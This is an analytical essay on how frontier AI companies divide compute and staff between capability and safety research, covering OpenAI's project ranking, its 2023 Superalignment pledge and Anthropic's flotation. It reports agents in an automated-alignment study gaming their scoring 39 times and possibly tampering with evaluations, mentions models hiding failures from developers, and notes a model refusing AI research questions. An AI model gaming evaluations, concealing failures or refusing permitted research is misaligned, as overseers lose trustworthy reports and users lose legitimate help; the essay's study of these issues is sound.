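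The review describes real progress since the early studies, which mostly found individual advocates improvising. Studies from 2023 onwards more often found formal roles, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines that left time for only superficial checks. Leaders often resisted responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups had even more trouble supporting it than large companies did.

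The more than 120 papers in the review are not all independent measurements of neglect. Most rely on what practitioners say, and people in many jobs think their own work deserves more money. The review also includes the studies by Rakova and colleagues and by Rismani and Moon, so it partly repeats evidence from earlier sections. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed. The tasks the literature covered most often were fairness testing, explanations of model decisions and documentation, none of which requires a large block of frontier compute.

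Competition puts particular pressure on frontier developers. In November 2026 Mint summarised an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that described tension at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI between workers worried about risk and managers intent on keeping their companies' place in the race. But Pachocki, one of the two executives who rank OpenAI's projects, also called the race to build self-improving models risky, according to Fortune (2026). He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. An executive who wants the whole industry to slow down can still turn down a study that would slow only his own company.

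Customers can influence safety policy because the company depends on their revenue. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported complaints about changes to Anthropic's data retention policies and about a powerful model that refused to answer AI research questions. A spokeswoman said the company's steps were necessary to keep models safe and prevent adversaries from misusing them. Anthropic later reversed its decision to stop offering zero data retention, which means not storing customers' requests. A former employee, Shaya Zarkesh, cites the reversal as an example of competitive pressure weakening safety policy. Customers may have good reasons to want their data deleted, but deletion leaves a safety team with less evidence of misuse to study.

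Commercial pressure also affects the choice of safety projects. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This framing works best when safety and product quality overlap, as in the last row of the table. If the coding test reveals that a model hides failures no customer has noticed, the case for the work depends on whether anyone senior cares about the danger itself.

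Deng and colleagues report a similar concern. Practitioners often persuade leaders by citing long-term profit, reputation, customer demand or regulation. But several of the studies warn that arguments from profit can reduce the work to branding, or lead companies to adopt only the measures that suit their business. A company could then spend generously on safety and still neglect risks that its customers cannot see.

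### The pressures on the researcher

Researchers have interests of their own, and the company is sometimes right to resist them. A paper about the coding test would attract the most attention if it showed a new and surprising form of deception in the latest model. The researcher's employer may get more use from two years of running the same test on every minor update, fixing false alarms and writing instructions for engineers, which few outsiders would want to read about. Some companies have begun to count documentation in staff performance targets, according to Deng and colleagues, which gives people a career reason to do work that would not make a paper.

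Publication can also serve the public when it does not serve the company. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that before the economics researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he accused it of discouraging research critical of AI's negative effects. A researcher who insists on publishing may therefore be protecting her reputation, informing outsiders about a risk, or both. Executives who want to keep a result private also have mixed motives, since some findings would help attackers.

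A well-known discovery can lead to an offer from a rival or money for a start-up, whereas a monitor used only inside one company is hard to show to anyone else. Landymore is sceptical of public resignations for a similar reason, suggesting that some are advertisements for the person leaving or for a new venture. Such statements can still be true, but the possible motive is a reason to look for specific evidence in them.

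A researcher can also become attached to a method. Someone who has spent three years learning to read a model's internal workings will probably see more problems that her method could solve than a newcomer would. She may also be the only person who understands how promising the method is. An executive who stops the project might be correcting her bias or might know less than she does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executive has formal authority over the project but may lack the information to use it well.

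A researcher who owns shares in the company has a financial stake in its success. This gives her a reason to prevent a serious accident if one would destroy the share price, but also a reason to avoid delays if investors mostly reward rapid releases. Giving the money away does not necessarily remove the conflict. An Anthropic employee who has pledged half of her shares to charity, a proportion the company has matched, may still want a high share price so that her donation is worth more.

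Belief in the company's mission is harder to classify as an interest, since it is often why people choose safety work. It can lead a researcher to accept dull tasks and lower pay. But if she believes the world is safer when her company leads, she may also accept arguments for moving quickly that she would reject if a rival made them.

### Anthropic after its flotation

Since Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it has had to deal with both equity and mission. Anthropic and OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public, both had to disclose risks to investors in a prospectus. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Investors therefore knew that safety could affect the business, but the warning does not commit the company to any particular spending.

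The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the first close would have about $570,000 at a valuation of $1 trillion. The company has more than 5,000 employees, so one person's safety study is unlikely to move the share price much, and her equity gives her little direct reward for doing it well. A delayed model might move the price, which would matter to every colleague with shares. Going public may therefore affect the researcher's own motivation less than it affects how willing sponsors and engineers are to support a project that causes delay.

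It could also help her. Once employees can sell their shares, some will have enough money to disagree with a manager without worrying about their next salary. No public evidence yet shows which effect is stronger, and Anthropic had been a public company for only nine days when Nolan's article appeared.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people cannot represent a staff of 5,000, and the growth began long before the flotation. Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher, had made a similar complaint when he left in early 2026. He wrote in his letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he gave few details.

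Zarkesh (2026) gives a fuller explanation in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November, so his first-hand knowledge of the company predates the flotation.

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's leaders and staff are unusually altruistic, and that this is part of the problem. If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He says the bar for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind seemed very high.

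The belief can also distort how people judge their rivals. Anthropic justifies its work at the frontier partly by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so a more generous view of OpenAI would weaken the case for Anthropic's speed. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to stay pessimistic about its competitors. Individual employees find it painful to consider that work they were proud of may have done harm. He says he did not see how far this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

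An executive who thinks that Anthropic's lead makes the world safer will value capability work more. In the two-task example, if that value doubles from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the best reward for capability work triples, from 0.36 to 1.09. An internal safety study that delays the next model by a month will then seem to have a serious drawback, even to someone who cares only about safety.

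Zarkesh's argument is plausible but hard to test, because someone who had correctly concluded that Anthropic's rivals were more dangerous would also want to keep it ahead. He acknowledges that a strong competitive position has value, and he credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These decisions show that the company will sometimes accept a disadvantage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similarly mixed judgement a month earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a substantial disadvantage, but he considers its safety culture inadequate, though relatively strong.

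Zarkesh worked mainly on capabilities and infrastructure, so he is a better witness to the company's general mood than to how it treated proposals from safety researchers. He also changed his mind during three months of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media, who have their own reasons for seeing Anthropic as they do.

Anthropic's public defence does not address his point about distorted judgement. In September the company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In November a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

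That kind of competition would bring the researcher's interests closer to the company's, and customers can sometimes create it. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining model decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Customers can judge whether an explanation is useful, but few can tell whether a model hides its failures from its developers, so they are unlikely to ask for the coding test or pay extra for a model that has passed it.

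## How compute is divided among competing projects

Customers are unlikely to pay for the coding test, so the researcher has to compete for the company's compute against projects whose benefits are easier to see. Her chances depend on the company's *compute allocation*, the recurring decision on how much compute each team or project gets. At OpenAI, two executives make this decision, and they have described in interviews how they do it.

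### Ranking 300 projects at OpenAI

Mark Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that he and Jakub Pachocki try to understand each of OpenAI's projects as well as they can before ranking them. They then tell the research staff of about 500 what the priorities are and allocate compute accordingly, so researchers can judge a project's priority by how much compute it gets. Chen said the hardest decisions were those where OpenAI could not fund a project for now.

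Some researchers try to get around the ranking. Chen called them "very creative" in the "backroom deals" they attempt for chips. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (June 2026), Brockman said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to divide it.

The reviews are also frequent. In 2024 OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), whose sources said a safety team had never received the 20% share the company had pledged. If the ranking now determines the budget, a project has to defend its compute six to twelve times a year instead of four. A study that needs three months of steady work could lose its compute before it has a result.

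In an interview from about March 2026 (published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), Pachocki said that OpenAI explicitly budgets a large part of its compute for the methods it considers most scalable. He conceded that this is not always the most efficient use, since the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects, but he worried about spreading them too thin. He sets priorities by asking whether researchers understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

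The coding test looks like a one-off if the researcher proposes it as a check on a single model. The proposal is stronger if the test can also be run on every later model. Pachocki also spoke warmly of *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A version of the test that compares this reasoning with the model's final report would suit his interests as well as his criteria.

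By June 2026, OpenAI was making its central decisions about fewer, larger projects. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), a Latent Space interview, Chen said the company was trying to be more "directive" about compute. It gives large amounts to its major bets, around three to five from each research organisation, and gives managers flexible pools. Managers can use these pools for work they believe in or to adjust the amounts that Chen and Pachocki have set.

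Chen said that some parts of OpenAI's research roadmap began with a researcher whose idea nobody at the top was promoting, and that "cold hard evidence" can change executives' minds. A flexible pool could help a researcher get that evidence by supplying compute for a first serious experiment, even if the project isn't ranked highly. But Chen didn't mention any part of the pools being reserved for safety, or even for exploration, so a manager could use all of hers to add compute to a major bet.

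### Refused requests and Chen's reply

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate an idea. A former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". The article also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

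Even a vice president could fail to get the compute he wanted. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. He left in January 2026 after seven years, following a stand-off with Pachocki, who thought the company's existing approach was more promising. Pachocki later told his interviewer that he was "a little confused" by the excitement over continual learning, since OpenAI's existing methods already aimed at it. The two men seem to have shared a goal but disagreed about the best way to reach it. People who rank projects for compute have to settle such disagreements before anyone knows who is right.

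Chen rejected the former employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" under way. In December, he had told Core Memory that exploration used more compute than training the final models did.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI can spend most of its compute on long-term research and still turn down people whose ideas lie outside language models. A count of hundreds of projects also doesn't show how much compute each one gets. The unnamed employees may resent decisions that went against them, and Chen was defending decisions he had helped to make. The complaints in the article were mostly about video, images and alternatives to language models, so they are weak evidence about safety work. The coding test might benefit from OpenAI's focus, because it examines the company's main product.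 The grants that were too small to validate an idea are more worrying for her, since a safety study given too little compute can use all of it and prove nothing.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate compute among model development, internal use and customer demand, according to the show notes for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview with the company's chief financial officer. Rao spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript page for the same interview. Anthropic runs its work on three types of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and can use them interchangeably, which makes it easier to move capacity from one purpose to another.

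These three uses do not show how much compute safety research receives, because a study of an unreleased model could count as model development and an internal monitor could count as internal use. The finance chief's involvement suggests that the amount left for research depends partly on how many customers want to use Claude that day. Similarly, OpenAI's Brockman has complained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

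The 2024 post by Google DeepMind's safety team does not show whether a safety project there competes in a ranking like OpenAI's, draws on compute set aside for safety, or depends on what its executive sponsor can obtain.

### Picking winners and lobbying for chips

Economists have studied the same problem with money. A company that moves cash between its divisions has an *internal capital market*. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters can create value this way even if it doesn't help the company as a whole raise more money. A bank can only decide whether to lend, but headquarters controls the projects and can move money from one to another, which Stein called *winner-picking*.

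Stein's model fits compute quite well, because a company cannot get many more chips at short notice and an idle chip is a waste. The model implies that winner-picking may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a few, focused projects. Chen named three research organisations at OpenAI: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. If each has three to five major projects, he and Pachocki would have nine to fifteen to follow closely instead of 300. They can make better decisions about those, but the small projects then depend on managers who have flexible pools of compute.

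Anyone who can move resources also attracts lobbying. In *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term *influence costs* for the losses from people's attempts to sway an organisation's decisions for their own benefit. These losses include the bad decisions that result from successful attempts and the resources spent limiting such attempts. At an AI company, influence costs would include the hours researchers spend on private deals, the chips that go to the best negotiator instead of the best project, and the extra reviews executives hold to prevent such deals.

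Milgrom and Roberts argue that if headquarters has the power to make good changes, it can also make harmful ones, and a harmful change may still benefit someone enough to be worth lobbying for. A company can either accept the lobbying or limit its own right to intervene and lose some worthwhile changes. Powell's *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* develops this idea and shows that rigid rules can be the best choice even if they look inefficient. It also considers the possibility that complex decisions are more open to lobbying, and ranking 300 technical projects, many of which only their own researchers fully understand, is a very complex decision.

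The diamond trade is a good example of such rigidity. Milgrom and Roberts cite an account of how De Beers made up a box of rough stones for each buyer and set a non-negotiable price. Anyone who refused a box was not invited to future sales. Buyers did not get exactly the stones they would have picked, but both sides saved the time they would have spent valuing and haggling over each stone. A *reserved share* is a part of compute set aside in advance for one purpose and closed to competing claims. It can save argument in the same way.

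Lobbying can also protect weak projects. In Scharfstein and Stein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, headquarters gives some division managers larger budgets to stop them from lobbying, and the stronger divisions subsidise the weaker ones. An AI company might similarly give compute to a senior researcher it fears losing to a rival. OpenAI did not do this for Tworek, a vice president, and let him leave instead.

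Winner-picking can do damage even without lobbying or mistakes. Brusco and Panunzi show that managers who value controlling funds may work less hard if they expect headquarters to move the money elsewhere, much as close supervision discourages initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model. Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein find a related trade-off when they compare internal funding with bank loans. Owners who allocate money themselves monitor projects more closely and can more easily reuse assets from a failing one, but they weaken managers' incentive to start something new, which may be the effect that matters most for employee-started safety work.

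### An example with 100 units

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for the next two months. Projects A, B and C would make its next model more capable, and their teams request 50, 30 and 20 units. The team for D, a safety project ranked fourth, requests 10. If executives allocate compute in order of rank, A, B and C use all 100 units and D gets none, even if it is almost as good as C. If they first reserve 10 units for safety, D gets its full request and C gets 10 units instead of 20.

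| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 units reserved for safety | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 units reserved, and A gives up 5 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 units reserved for safety | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The value of the reserve depends on what C can do with half its compute. Suppose executives value C's full result at 12 points and D's at 8. If C's value rises in proportion to its compute, 10 units still produce 6 points, so C and D together are worth 14, compared with 12 for C alone. The ranking was wrong here because it was based on each project's total value rather than its value per unit of compute, which is 0.8 points for D and 0.6 for C.

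Now suppose that C needs at least 15 units to yield a result. The reserve takes 10 units from C and leaves it with 10, so C produces nothing. The company gains 8 points but loses the 12 that C would have produced, less whatever A and B can achieve with C's remaining 10 units.

Executives may be able to avoid most of this loss by adjusting the other projects' allocations. If they take 5 units from A, C gets the 15 it needs and all four projects can run. C is then worth 9 points and D 8, a gain of 5 over ranking alone, so the change is worthwhile as long as A loses less than 5 points. Reducing the reserve to 5 units would also let C run. But D may need a minimum too, and half of its request might be too little to produce a useful result.

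Central ranking works better than a fixed share when executives know the projects well and several projects need a large minimum amount of compute to produce anything. It also works better when priorities change quickly, for instance after a test reveals a new danger. A fixed share can leave chips idle if the safety team has no study ready, unless other teams may borrow them. It can also shift lobbying to what counts as safety work, since anyone whose capability project makes a model slightly more reliable will want part of the reserved compute.

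Ranking tends to disadvantage small projects whose value is hard to measure. A safety study can fall just below the cut-off in every round, leaving safety with no compute for a year even though no executive decided on that outcome. Like the bonus formula, a ranking can also leave out harm to people outside the company. A reserved share of compute can make up for that omission, but only if whoever sets its size cares about such harm.

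OpenAI already reserves compute within its capability research. Pachocki budgets compute for scalable methods that many small requests can't use up, and he defends this even though dividing the compute differently might sometimes be more efficient. The same argument would support reserving compute for safety work, which is also easy to postpone in favour of work with quicker results.

### AI agents as a substitute for staff

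The researcher also asked for two colleagues. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may now be able to do some of their work. Anthropic published one study of the idea in April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, and a larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. (The first author is Chen Yueh-Han of the Anthropic Fellows Program, not OpenAI's Mark Chen.)

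The study covered ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
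- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or imitating a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance the method closed. A method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero, and a method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

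For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

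The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. Yet the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers add that staff at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

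A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the evaluation itself. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

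Much safety research lies outside that limit. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly believe it had made a model safe. Experienced staff may not prevent this, but the argument is a good reason to keep people who can question the agents' results.

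For the narrower kind of project, agents are cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid a human researcher $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. These figures exclude the chips for training, but 150 methods at half an hour each need only 75 chip-hours. A manager could probably find that in a flexible pool, so a shortage of compute or staff need not stop a project of this size.

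The coding test needs far more compute because it concerns a large unreleased model. If the researcher needs 64 chips for three weeks, for example, she will use 32,256 chip-hours, about 430 times as much. Agents might do some of her colleagues' work on the code, but they cannot make the model smaller. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each experiment takes a long time to run. For projects like these, compute and access to the model now probably limit her more than headcount does.

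She would still have an important job, because agents need a benchmark to improve on and new failures often have none. Her test could supply one. Agents could then search for a remedy while she checked whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to pass the test.

Agents can also increase competition for chips. A researcher who once had time for three experiments can now propose dozens, and so can everyone else. Pachocki said OpenAI was already using Codex, its coding agent, for most of its programming by about March 2026, so capability teams with higher priority for compute can also request more of it.

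## Resources promised or moved from the top: the 20% pledge and the transfers of 2026

As competition for chips grows, a reserved share of compute becomes more valuable to safety researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI appeared to reserve one when it announced that 20% of its compute would go to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team at the centre of the promise lasted about ten months. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic transferred staff and compute to safety work, rather than promising resources over several years.

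### The promise of July 2023

The 20% pledge appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wrote that existing methods depend on people supervising a model, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore started the Superalignment team, led by the two of them, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problem.

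They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then run it on a very large scale. The team would have to train models on tasks that people can't easily judge, using other AI systems to help with evaluation. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model, and train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. All of this takes chips, and running the automated researcher at scale would take a great many.

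Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Many of the new team's members were therefore continuing in the same field with much more official support. They had a permanent remit and a sponsor, Sutskever, who sat on the company's board.

OpenAI described the compute in two ways in the same post. In the opening summary, it said it was starting a new team, Superalignment, and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as if the compute belonged to the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. This second description left executives free to decide who would work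 on the problem.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount, while its total was certain to grow. This limit was also easy to miss. Leike himself left it out when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it included chips the company had yet to buy.

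### Refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said OpenAI never set aside the promised compute for Superalignment. The team got its compute through the same quarterly budget as everyone else, and got far less than the announcement had led people to expect.

Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's questions.

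The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas. The number of papers a safety team publishes is therefore a poor measure of whether it has enough resources, because researchers who can't run a large experiment will usually run a small one and publish that.

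Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and both accounts may be right. A team that needs an influential advocate to get the resources it was promised is not much better off than one with an ordinary sponsor and no promise.

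Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

Leike signed his statement, but Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Neither Leike nor the sources gave figures, though the sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

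Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and describing an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Superalignment existed to prepare for future systems, so a team that depended on their support had lost some of it, both for its purpose and for its budget. Their view is reasonable, and many safety researchers would agree that they learn more from experiments on real models.

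### How much is 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% each year for four years, or 5% each year for four years. It could even mean 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

These readings depend on what "compute" refers to. If it means a set of chips, a fifth of them for four years is 20% of the 2023 capacity every year. If it means a quantity of work, such as everything those chips can do in one year, a fifth of that spread over four years is 5% a year.

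Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total then triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The tripling is not an estimate of OpenAI's growth. The table shows the promised compute as a share of each year's total.

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
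| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

A reader who missed "secured to date" would expect 800 units over the four years. The most generous reading of the actual wording gives 80, and the other two readings give 20. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but even if the company's total only doubled each year, 80 units would be about 5% of the four-year total.

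Even the smaller amounts could have been useful. Twenty units in the first year would be a fifth of the company's compute, which is a lot for 25 people. With a fixed number of chips, the team could also repeat the same experiment in year four. But a team studying the newest models needs more compute as the models grow. If an experiment on the latest model needs three times as much compute each year, chips that are enough for 27 experiments in the first year are enough for only one in the fourth.

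OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year. If it had planned to save most of the compute for late in the project, it would presumably have told the team. Such a schedule would have been defensible, because the team was meant to build an automated researcher first and then run many copies of it, which would have needed the most compute.

The vagueness also makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. By Kahn's account, Superalignment did not get 20% of the 2023 compute stock in its first year. It may have got 5% or 1%. If the promise applied to the whole company and allowed OpenAI to provide the compute later, OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfil it.

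### What OpenAI said afterwards

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it was still upholding the commitment, which it described as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

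The original post partly supports this answer, since OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute. But the answer also broadened the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In the post, OpenAI had described Superalignment's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. A researcher reading the post in 2023 would not have expected that existing work to count towards the 20%.

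The wider category makes the promise much easier to keep. For example, OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, but if monitoring counts as safety compute, OpenAI could meet the pledge several years late without giving any chips to research projects.

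The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put former employees and executives under oath, so it might have produced better evidence. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

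Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed computing power for its commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This may be true of her own team, which worried about matters such as a few companies controlling most AI capability, but Superalignment's whole plan depended on large amounts of compute.

The Mendocino Voice's account of her evidence doesn't mention the 20% pledge. It also says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but Kahn reported the team's end in May of that year. Kahn's date is more reliable because he wrote within days of the event, while she was recalling it two years later. The reporter could also have made the error.

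ABC News reported that the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about the dangers of AI, and this may have limited what they asked. Several witnesses disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had given up its safety commitments, according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors were deciding Musk's legal claims, so their verdict doesn't establish how many chips Superalignment received.

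### Where the chips went after OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI next moved resources towards safety on a large scale after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It had paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold that day. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

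A measurement that OpenAI published in September suggests that pausing capability work does not leave more compute for safety work. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

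Astra's rough size can also be worked out from these percentages. The 17.2% rise in the other classes replaced 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall, so those classes must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. Out of every 100 units in the workloads OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models went from about 25.5 to 10.4 and the others from 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell only to 97.7.

OpenAI interprets this as evidence of flexibility, because compute stays valuable and moves to other uses when the company adds new controls. The Next Web is less impressed and reads the figures as showing how little a restriction slows down even a company that wanted it to work. The restriction may still have achieved its main purpose of keeping a dangerous model in a safer place. One week is also too short to show what happens when a restriction lasts for months and the less urgent uses for the chips run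 out.

The measurement can't show how much of the freed compute went to safety work, because OpenAI sorted the chips by class of model, not by the purpose of the experiment. The 17.2% would include both a safety study on an older model and an attempt to make that model better at programming. The restriction would have applied to a safety study of Astra.

Freed compute may never reach a safety project, as the earlier example with 100 units shows. Projects A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 units, and the safety project D, ranked fourth, has none. Suppose a security rule takes 30 units from A. If B and C have no use for more, D gets the 10 units it needs and 20 are left over. But if the teams behind B and C each ask for another 15, they take all 30 and D still gets nothing.

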